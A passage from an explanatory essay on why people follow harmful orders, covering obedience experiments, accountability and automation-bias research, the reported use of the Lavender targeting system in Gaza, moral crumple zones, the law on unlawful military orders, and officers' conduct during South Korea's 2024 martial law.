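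Researchers also disagree about what the measure captures. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research in which people perceive the gap as shorter whenever they see one event as causing another, whether or not anyone intended it. If that is right, longer estimates under orders may reflect attention or beliefs about causes more than a lost sense of authorship. The responsibility ratings don't have this problem, but people who have just hurt someone have an obvious reason to say they weren't responsible.

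### People who only pass an order on

Many people in a chain of command neither decide on the harm nor carry it out. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested this position in Australia in 1974 by splitting the teacher's role in Milgram's obedience experiment in two. Of those who only relayed the experimenter's orders to give shocks, 54% went to the end, compared with 28% of those who had to press the switches. This is the best behavioural evidence that intermediaries comply more readily than the people who carry out the harm.

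People who give orders may not take on the sense of responsibility that their subordinates lose. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the first experiment, with usable data from 35 women, agents' estimates of the delay rose from 437 milliseconds to 487 when a commander told them what to do (d = 0.73), the study's sign of a weaker sense of agency. Commanders gave almost the same estimates when they issued the orders (477) as when they only watched an agent choose (475).

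When asked, commanders rated their own responsibility at 82%, compared with 41% for agents under orders. They may have felt responsible, or they may have given the answer they thought a decent person would give. Commanders gave their orders aloud, while agents pressed a key, so the lack of hand movement could explain part of the difference in time estimates.

Delegating the shocks did not reliably lead the women to choose more of them. In the first experiment, they chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 out of 60, compared with 29.2). In the second, with 31 women, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3, compared with 36.3).

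In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants sometimes decided whether a third person should shock the victim, and sometimes relayed the experimenter's decision. In another condition, a simple machine pressed the button on their command. Participants watched the victim's hand twitch on live video in every condition.

The first study recruited 40 people and produced usable brain scans from 23. The second recruited 48 and produced about 30 usable recordings of electrical brain activity.

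| Measure | Relaying an order | Commanding a human | Commanding a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility, first study | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Felt responsibility, second study | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Shocks per 60 trials, first study | 24.6 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Shocks per 60 trials, second study | 27.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 |

People who relayed orders felt much less responsible than people who gave them, by 0.65 to 1.0 standard deviations. The time estimates did not differ between the roles. The scans did not either, but with 23 people they could detect only a very large difference. The experimenter ordered a shock on half of the relay trials, so the shock counts are hard to compare. In each study, only 10 people refused to pass on some of the orders to shock while still following the harmless ones, which is more telling than the shock counts.

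Caspar and colleagues also compared these scans with those of people in the 2020 study who had given the shocks themselves. Intermediaries responded less to the victim's pain than people who had freely chosen to press the button (d = 0.69), but those two groups also differed in whether they had a choice. The difference between intermediaries and people who had pressed the button under orders was smaller and not significant (d = 0.44, p = 0.11). The scans are therefore weak evidence that relaying an order dulls the response to pain more than carrying it out does. The lower sense of responsibility is a more likely explanation of Kilham and Mann's result.

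The machine condition is relevant to work with AI because a machine replaces the person who carries out the command. In the second study, participants felt more responsible when a machine rather than a human carried out their command, and one of three brain responses to the victim's pain was reliably stronger (d = 0.49). Responsibility ratings in the first study showed no such difference. People may find it harder to share blame with a device that presses a button than with a colleague. But the device made no decisions, and someone who approves a name that software selected may well feel that the software shares the blame.

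### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The best-known case of this kind is an Israeli system called Lavender. In *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible bombing targets. His account of how officers worked with it is based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian. Much of the later coverage repeats the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm what the officers said.

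According to the officers, early in the war the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer who says staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. In that time they checked that the target was male. Common Dreams quotes a source, B., who said the check took "just a few seconds" and indicated that officers had checked more at first.

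This kind of check can catch a record that belongs to a woman, but a man the software marked by mistake will pass it. The officers estimated that about 10% of the people marked were marked wrongly. If that rate held across tens of thousands of names, thousands of people were on the list by mistake, and a 20-second check would rarely find them.

The Conversation describes two other systems: Habsora, which generated lists of buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family. An officer who approved a man's name could foresee that relatives might die with him, but the reported check did not require the officer to look at who lived in the house.

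The Israeli military disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that intelligence officers do use AI, but that the output is advisory and humans make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, the military denied using any AI system that identifies militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

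| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Israeli intelligence officers use AI tools in targeting | The military and the anonymous officers |
| A person approves each target | The military and the anonymous officers |
| Analysts examine each target independently | The military |
| Approval took about 20 seconds and covered only the target's sex | Anonymous officers |
| About 10% of the people marked were not militants | Anonymous officers |

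Both sides could be right about the rules, because an army can require an independent examination that officers skip when they are under pressure to produce targets. Nobody outside the military has published the logs showing how long approvals took, and those logs wouldn't show what the officers were thinking.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it doesn't show that low exposure caused them to comply. Israel was at war after the attack of 7 October 2023, and many of them presumably believed in the cause, wanted revenge or feared the consequences of slowing down. But the account does suggest that the procedure gave them few chances to think of an objection. An officer who checks only that the target is male can approve 180 names in an hour, but won't see the reasons for doubt that a file might contain, such as a shared name or an old phone number.

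### Workers who don't know what the work is for

The Maven crowd workers and the Somali transcribers in Kenya were further from any strike than the officers in Gaza and, more importantly, did not know about one. Outlines of buildings are useful for maps, deliveries, insurance and disaster relief, but they can also train software that looks for targets.

Some workers suspect that their work will be used for harm but aren't sure. The decision rule can cover them by splitting M, the moral loss from complying, into two factors, **M = hm**. Here m is the loss the worker would feel if the harm were certain, and h is the worker's own estimate of the chance that the task contributes to it. A labeller who would never knowingly help to bomb anyone has a high m. But if she thinks there is a 2% chance that the images she is labelling are for a weapon, hm is still small, and a modest payment outweighs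 it.

Principals can keep h low without lying by hiring through two or three intermediaries, describing the task in general terms and cutting it into pieces too small to interpret. Each step may have ordinary reasons, including trade secrets and privacy, so secrecy alone doesn't prove that a principal expects objections. A worker may also keep h low by not asking questions, especially if they could lose her the next batch of tasks.

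Labellers can refuse harmful work only if someone tells them who the customer is and what the work is for before they start. The high completion rate on tasks without this disclosure is therefore not evidence of whether labellers are willing to do harm. A cheap and informative experiment would be to tell a random half of a labelling workforce that the customer is military and count who declines, but no one appears to have run it.

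### Numbing and distress

Even if distance makes compliance easier, showing people as much of the harm as possible may not be the best approach for organisations, because repeated exposure can weaken people's reaction to it. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) allowed for this within a single session in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, an experiment with 144 young Rwandans. They added a separate block in which everyone watched the same number of shocks, because people who had seen more of them might respond less to each.

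Repeated exposure over months or years can also cause lasting distress. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting guilt, shame or anger of people who did something they believe was wrong, or failed to prevent it. Drone crews are useful to study because they are physically safe and far from their targets but often see them in detail. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for a 2014 paper, and 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers cite rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Watching from a distance evidently does some harm, but it seems to do less than being there, at least by this measure.

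The survey measured operators' symptoms, not whether they refused orders. A distressed operator might refuse a strike, ask for a transfer, or keep working and drink. The survey also covered only people still in the job, so it missed anyone who had already left because of what they had seen.

Content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from social media, have similar problems even though they don't cause the harm they watch. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A year earlier, moderators in Phoenix told The Verge that colleagues made dark jokes and smoked marijuana during breaks to numb themselves. These accounts make it plausible that people learn to feel less about what they see. They can't show how feeling less affects obedience to harmful instructions, because a moderator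 who deletes a video of a murder is usually doing something good.

A workforce can also become less sensitive without any individual changing. If 40 people in a team of 100 find the work very distressing, and half of the distressed people leave each year while everyone else stays, only 10 of the remaining 70 will be distressed after two years. An observer who surveyed the team at that point might conclude that people had got used to the work, when most of the distressed people had left. Resigning spares the people who leave, but it also removes the colleagues most likely to refuse the next harmful instruction.

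### When seeing the harm leads to refusal

The Rwandan experiment comes closest to testing whether a person's reaction to suffering predicts refusal. An experimenter ordered participants, all students born after the 1994 genocide, to give another student mildly painful shocks. Participants could refuse without losing their basic payment. Those whose brains responded more strongly to the sight of the victim's pain refused more often (standardised coefficient 0.45), as did those who said they felt more responsible (0.27).

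Half of the participants were students in Belgium, who refused 36% of the orders to give a shock, and half were students in Rwanda, who refused 4%. Exposure to the harm explains little of this difference, because both groups saw the victim's hand and their brain responses to its pain were similar. Participants who scored higher on submission to authority refused less, which suggests that many who noticed the pain still thought they should obey. Because the researchers pooled the two groups to estimate the coefficients, other differences between the groups may account for some of the apparent effect of the pain response.

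In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, the Belgian officer cadets who refused more often also reported afterwards that they had felt worse about the shocks (correlations of 0.47 and 0.59 in the two runs). Their pain ratings during the task correlated much more weakly with refusal (0.18, not statistically significant). Some of the guilt they reported may therefore have been a way of explaining their refusals to themselves. *When the brain says “No!”* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024), a similar study of civilians, found more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective among people who refused more often. This is also a correlation, and the participants could refuse freely.

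People who know what the pain feels like can still inflict it. In the first 2016 experiment, Caspar and colleagues found that participants who started as victims and received many shocks went on to give many when it was their turn. That comparison included only 11 people, and the same tendency in the second experiment was not statistically significant. Still, the finding fits what soldiers and police officers sometimes say about enemies who have hurt their friends, which is that they see the enemies' suffering clearly and think it is deserved.

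Exposure to harm seems most likely to make people refuse when they see the harm before they act, believe that their own act will cause it, and don't think the victim deserves it. Many AI systems, by design, don't show people the harm before they act. An officer who approves a name or a claims worker who confirms an end date finds out afterwards what happened, if at all, so any reaction can affect only later cases.

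## Who will answer for the act

People who never see the harm they do may still act more carefully if they expect to answer for it. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds might examine it for longer if she thought a judge would one day ask her why she approved it. Experiments partly support this idea, but the effect depends heavily on what the person asking wants to hear.

### When accountability improves judgement

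Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge and choose when they expect to explain themselves. They concluded that only a narrow kind of accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a decision than about the result. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for arguments to support their position. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

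An earlier experiment shows all three reactions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants anonymity, while the others expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with someone whose politics were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others wrote them afterwards. Scorers rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 (one-sided) to 7 (relating several considerations to each other).

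| Listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Position, thoughts written first (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Politics unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Participants thought in more complex terms when they didn't know the listener's politics, but only if they hadn't yet taken a position. Those who had already taken a position thought less carefully when they expected to defend it than when they didn't. Participants who knew the listener's politics and had time to think shifted their views towards the listener's.

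The differences are modest, since every average was near the bottom of the scale. One of the two scorers also knew which condition the answers came from, and participants risked only an awkward conversation. Still, the results suggest that the timing of a review matters. An engineer who has to explain a project to an outside reviewer before it starts is in roughly the position that helped participants. If the review comes after a year's work, she will probably put her effort into defending the project.

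### Accountability and automated aids

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability makes people check a machine's output. Their experiment built on a simulated flying task, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In the original study, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

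The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six. They guessed that the aid gave correct advice about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain their errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

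In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students the same kind of task and told some groups that they would have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their tracking. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations than students who didn't have to justify anything. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this effect. This matters for offices that measure staff by the number of cases they close, because that makes staff accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

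Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' safety, so being asked to explain themselves to a researcher may add little.

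Telling people they are responsible may also fail if they don't know what to look for. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and Prassl (2023) studied people who used an AI system to select job applicants. Reminding them of their responsibility did not make them check the system's recommendations more, but telling them about its errors did.

Everyone in all of these tasks wanted the right answer, so a student who noticed that the gauge contradicted the aid had no reason to ignore the gauge. A claims worker whose manager wants shorter stays does have a reason to ignore contradictory evidence, and being accountable to that manager will not help the patient.

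### Answering to the person who gave the instruction

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by asking "Who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with what consequences. People conform when they know the views of those they must answer to, as an employee does if he or she has to answer to the principal.

Under the decision rule, a person complies when B + qR > M + pS. Accountability to a court or an outside inspector raises p, the chance of receiving punishment S for complying. Accountability to the principal raises q, the chance of receiving punishment R for refusing. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the reward B is 1, the moral loss M is 3, and R and S are both 10. An employee who sees her manager every week might put q at 0.8 and, because a court is unlikely to hear of the matter, p at 0.1. She complies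 because 9 is more than 4. If the manager would hardly notice a refusal but an inspector reads every file, q might be 0.1 and p 0.5. She then refuses because 2 is less than 8. An organisation could describe the employee as highly accountable in either case.

Professionals can also adjust what they say to suit a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers see the same danger for intelligence analysts, who may avoid telling politicians anything unwelcome if they depend entirely on politicians' approval. They also warn that analysts who answer only to each other may stop producing anything politicians can use.

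Another weakness of accountability for results is that people can manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year. They produced the increases by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. The alleged target at UnitedHealth, to keep stays within 1% of a program's projection, would also be accountability for a result, and staff could meet it without anyone asking whether the patient could walk.

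Accountability for following a sound procedure avoids this, but people can come to follow the procedure without thinking. An approval record with a time and a name on it looks like oversight even if the officer checked only that the target was male. The value of a named sign-off or a written order, both discussed later as controls, therefore depends on the person who reads it.

Being answerable to a bad boss probably leads to worse outcomes. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, cites a study that linked accountability to worse outcomes for employees with abusive supervisors. In none of these studies did the person whom participants answered to ask for something harmful, so it is an inference that people comply more with harmful instructions when they answer to the person giving them. Milgram's obedience experiments are consistent with this inference. His participants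 answered only to the experimenter and obeyed much less when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, but the experimenter's absence from the room also changed things other than accountability.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems, and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone, in the definition published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent.

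One case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts Elish's argument that the main causes lay in the interaction between the autopilot and the crew. In her account, no certification covered that interaction, and the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its own certification recognised, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

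*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road, after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the way people lose attention when a machine does nearly all the work.

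Blame can fall on operators for practical reasons. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) calls them "liability sinks" and points out that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, even when someone else is more culpable. Its examples include hospital doctors who use AI recommendations and people who supervise vehicles remotely.

Experiments on blame partly support the idea. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person. However, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found in three studies that people often blamed a machine driver about as much as a human driver in a similar role. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites research in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar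 degree for bail decisions, and blamed machines more when the machines acted without human input.

These findings are compatible because people may blame the machine a good deal and still blame its operator more than they would if a colleague had shared the work. If people blame a machine less when a human has a part in its decisions, a company has a reason to keep a human involved even if that person can't change much. Prosecutors also need a person or company to charge, even if survey respondents blame the car.

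### Careful or passive operators

Operators who know they will be blamed might become more careful, or they might give up trying. Which they do should depend on whether being careful makes any difference.

Suppose that a machine makes recommendations of which a share e are wrong, and that a check by the operator would reduce the share of wrong approvals to f. The operator expects punishment S with probability p for each wrong approval. If c is the cost of the check in time, effort and annoyed superiors, then checking is worthwhile for someone who cares only about blame when

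**(e − f)pS > c**

A moral crumple zone raises p. If an operator can halve an error rate of 10% by checking, each check removes 0.05pS of expected punishment, so a higher p gives her a stronger reason to check. If she only has time to confirm that a target is male, the error rate might fall from 10% to 9.8%, and the check would remove 0.002pS, one twenty-fifth as much. If checking doesn't reduce errors at all (f = e), no punishment can make it worthwhile, because her expected punishment is the same whether or not she checks.

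The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment were well placed to catch the aid's errors, because the correct reading was always on the screen and they could ignore the aid. Accountability made them more careful, as the formula would suggest. If their account is right, the officers who approved names from Lavender had neither the time nor the files to check them.

An operator can also avoid wrong approvals by rejecting everything the machine recommends, but employers limit this by punishing rejections. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that staff face discipline for departing from the program's projected discharge date. If so, following the program is safer even for an employee who expects blame when it goes wrong, because everyone else follows it too and anyone who overrules it has to explain the decision alone.

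The design of the software can add to the passivity. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, says a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she warns that accountability can erode if a computer weakens its user's sense of moral agency. Operators would then feel less responsible when they act but still be blamed later. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams that use AI, suggests that this can cause moral injury. Some of these operators understand the situation but feel like cogs in a machine, and others never had the information to understand it.

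Another, simpler reason the moral crumple zone may not make people careful is that they don't expect to be blamed. Someone who has supervised a car through hundreds of uneventful hours may think the chance of a fatal crash, and so of a prosecution, is close to zero. No experiment appears to have measured how carefully operators work when they will be blamed for outcomes they can't control. The available evidence suggests that blame will make operators more careful only where they have the time, information and authority to overrule the machine.

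### Lawful, unlawful and manifestly unlawful orders

Soldiers are unusual among agents because refusing a lawful order is a crime. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, courts infer that an order is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it at his own risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

An order gives a soldier only a limited defence. The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders, allowed obedience to orders as a reason for a lighter sentence but not as a defence. The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. Under Article 33, someone charged with a war crime can use an order as a defence only if they had a legal duty to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.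 The American rule for courts-martial is similar. The defence fails if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

Two massacres helped shape the standard. In 1956 Israeli border police in Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers who were returning from work and didn't know about a new curfew. The court that convicted several of the policemen held that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order, making its illegality obvious to anyone who isn't blind or corrupt. In 1968 American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had acted on orders, but a court martial convicted him of murdering 22 people, and a military appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973.

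| Order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No liability for obeying | Punishable |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | Usually has a defence, unless he knew | Safe only if a court later agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | No defence | Has done his duty |

In the middle row, the law gives a cautious soldier more reason to obey than to refuse, because the order protects him if he is wrong to obey, but nothing protects him if he is wrong to refuse. Armies want it this way because a unit in which everyone debated each order would not last long in battle. The people who suffer for this are those harmed by orders that are unlawful but don't look it.

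Civilian officials who refuse an order normally risk their jobs, not prison. In the United States, a 2017 law forbids federal agencies to punish employees for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. That doesn't help an employee who objects to something harmful but legal, or whose agency insists the scheme is lawful, as Australian officials did for years about the automated welfare debts known as Robodebt.

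### Immunity for officials and contractors

Officials who comply may also have protection from lawsuits. Under the American doctrine of qualified immunity, someone who sues an official personally over a constitutional violation has to show that the official violated a clearly established right. A new use of AI is likely to lack a close precedent, so the first official to try it may be the hardest to sue successfully. For ordinary wrongs such as negligence, a 1988 law generally makes the US government the defendant instead of a federal employee who was acting within the scope of the job.

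In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution for official acts. The ruling did not extend this immunity to subordinates who carry out a president's orders, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes. A subordinate who believes a promise of a pardon will expect a lower chance of punishment.

Government contractors are also protected from some liability. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for carrying out what the government validly authorised and directed. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The court held that a maker of military equipment isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them,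 and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

Under these conditions, a company has good reason to disclose the dangers it finds, so an engineer who writes a frank memo about error rates may be helping her employer. But once the government has the warning, the company is safest if it builds exactly what the specification describes. *Boyle* may be difficult to apply to a machine-learning model because, although a specification can set an accuracy target, much of the model's behaviour comes from training data, and no official approved that behaviour line by line.

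Contractors lose their *Yearsley* immunity if they go beyond their instructions. In November 2024 a federal jury ordered the contractor CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, to pay $42 million to three former detainees. CACI denied wrongdoing and appealed. The three men had first sued in 2008, and the 16-year delay suggests that the chance of being held liable may be small even where a contractor has no immunity. The damages would also come from the company, so an engineer who expects her employer to pay has little personal reason to fear a similar verdict.

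### An AI-related order in the grey area

In an invented case, a captain in the US Army works in a unit that approves targets. Software scores people by how closely their phone use and contacts resemble those of known fighters. Her colonel orders her to approve every adult man who scores above a threshold, without opening his file unless the software marks it for review. The unit's lawyer has cleared the procedure. The captain has heard that an internal check found about one name in ten was wrong.

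The order doesn't direct her to kill civilians, so it isn't manifestly unlawful. A 10% error rate isn't unlawful in itself either, since human analysts also make mistakes and the law of war excuses honest and reasonable ones. But the law does require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, commanders must also presume that a person is a civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

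Whether the order is lawful therefore depends on facts that the captain may not have. Relying on the score may be the best anyone can do if the unit is under fire and has minutes to act, but opening the files seems feasible if they are one click away and the strikes are planned for the next day. She would also need to know what the score adds to other intelligence and whether someone else verifies the target before the strike.

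If she obeys and a court later finds the procedure unlawful, she can point to the order and the lawyer's approval. If she refuses the whole procedure, she risks a court martial in which the judge starts by inferring that the order was lawful. The law therefore mostly favours obedience, even though the expected number of wrongful deaths could be large.

The order is a much weaker defence for the captain if she opens a file, finds that the man recently bought his phone second-hand from a fighter, and still approves him as a target. She then has a specific reason to think that he is a civilian. Someone who thinks only about her own liability therefore has a reason not to open the file. The law limits this incentive, because the defence also fails if an ordinary person would have known. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that people who follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence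 that is easy to reach are plausibly negligent. It uses the term "strong automation bias" for people who have seen that evidence and still follow the machine. The colonel's order pushes the captain towards negligence by presenting it as procedure.

Short of refusing outright, she can ask the lawyer whether the approval took the error rate into account, ask the colonel for permission to open files when time allows, or decline a single name and give the reason. Declining one name is probably the easiest option to defend, since she can say she is applying the presumption of civilian status rather than defying the colonel. But it does the least about the other names on the list.

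### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty members of the US armed forces. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if someone ordered them to violate it. In a column for The Conversation, political scientists Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, who worked on the survey, wrote that 9% said they would obey any order.

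The survey is good evidence that most of these troops know the rule, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse. The Amsterdam study of students found that people can be badly wrong about their own obedience. The survey question also removes most of what makes refusal difficult. It states that the order is illegal, whereas a real order usually comes with a claim that it is lawful, and respondents answer without a commander in the room and without risking their pensions. Some may also have given the approved answer because they learned it in training.

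The 9% may instead be too high, because some of those respondents may have meant only that they trust their commanders not to give unlawful orders, and might refuse one if they received it. But even a small number of obedient people can be enough if a commander is free to choose whom to ask. If 9% of a battalion of 800 would obey any order, the commander could choose from 72 people.

### What South Korean commanders did

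On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down a door and drag out the lawmakers. Kwak said he did not obey. Yoon denied giving such an order.

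Other officers slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to restricted airspace over Seoul, repeatedly withheld permission for special forces helicopters because he did not know why they were flying. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander had ordered him to go into the Assembly building and bring out lawmakers. Cho told the troops following behind not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

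Shortly after one in the morning, less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

A yes-or-no question about obeying unlawful orders would not have captured how these officers behaved. Most of the troops went where Yoon sent them, and some broke windows to get into the Assembly. Kwak sent his forces and balked only at the last step, and prosecutors charged him over his part in the operation. Kim caused a delay by applying an ordinary rule about flight permissions, so he didn't need to decide whether martial law was constitutional, and his superiors could not easily call the delay mutiny.

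The officers also had unusually strong reasons to expect that someone would hold them to account, none of which applies to an officer approving names at a desk. Television and phones showed the soldiers' movements live, and crowds outside the Assembly argued with them face to face. South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 over an earlier military takeover.

Nobody knew that night whether martial law would hold, so the officers could not tell whether they risked punishment from their superiors for refusing or from a court for obeying. An officer who moved slowly could defend himself to either. After Yoon's defeat, every officer had a motive to describe confusion or caution as resistance, which makes their later testimony harder to assess. The late helicopters and the troops who stopped short of the bridge are better evidence than anyone's explanation of them.

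## Pay, equity and careers

An engineer who refuses a harmful instruction usually risks losing a salary, shares in the company and perhaps the next job, whereas a soldier who refuses an order can go to prison. In the decision rule, the engineer's losses are part of R, the punishment for refusing, while a bonus for going along is part of B. Researchers have studied B far more than R, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

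### How much people lie for money

In a standard experiment on money and dishonesty, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives, say, a dollar for each point. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group average 3.5, so a higher average means that some people lied. If everyone claimed the maximum payment, the average would be 6.

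Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 429 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. At a dollar a point, the average report would be about 4.1. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to about $50, and larger stakes hardly changed how much people lied.

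After further experiments, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest may partly explain why stakes have a weak effect. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found in 2017 that higher pay did increase lying when participants only had to say whether a die roll matched a number they had thought of, so nobody could catch them. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that also included games in which one player can mislead another, found that the size of the reward made some difference. Small increases in pay seem to have a weak effect on lying, which may grow when people feel sure that nobody will find out.

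A threat to someone's livelihood differs from these stakes in kind as well as size. Participants who report the true roll lose nothing they already had. An employee who refuses an instruction may lose the income that pays the rent, and people generally try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Participants also decide alone, while an employee often has a manager who insists that the work is acceptable. The experiments give some reason to doubt that a modest bonus would persuade many people to do something they think wrong, but they are almost no help in predicting what the same people would do to keep their jobs.

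### Misconduct for the employer's benefit

Liars in the die experiments keep the money, but someone who carries out a harmful instruction at work often does it for the organisation, and may find the act easier to justify because it doesn't feel selfish. In two 2010 field studies, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

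These questionnaire answers can't establish that loyalty causes misconduct, but they suggest that generous pay could affect compliance in two ways. It gives people more to lose, which raises R, and it may make them feel they owe the company something, which would lower M, their moral reluctance to comply.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

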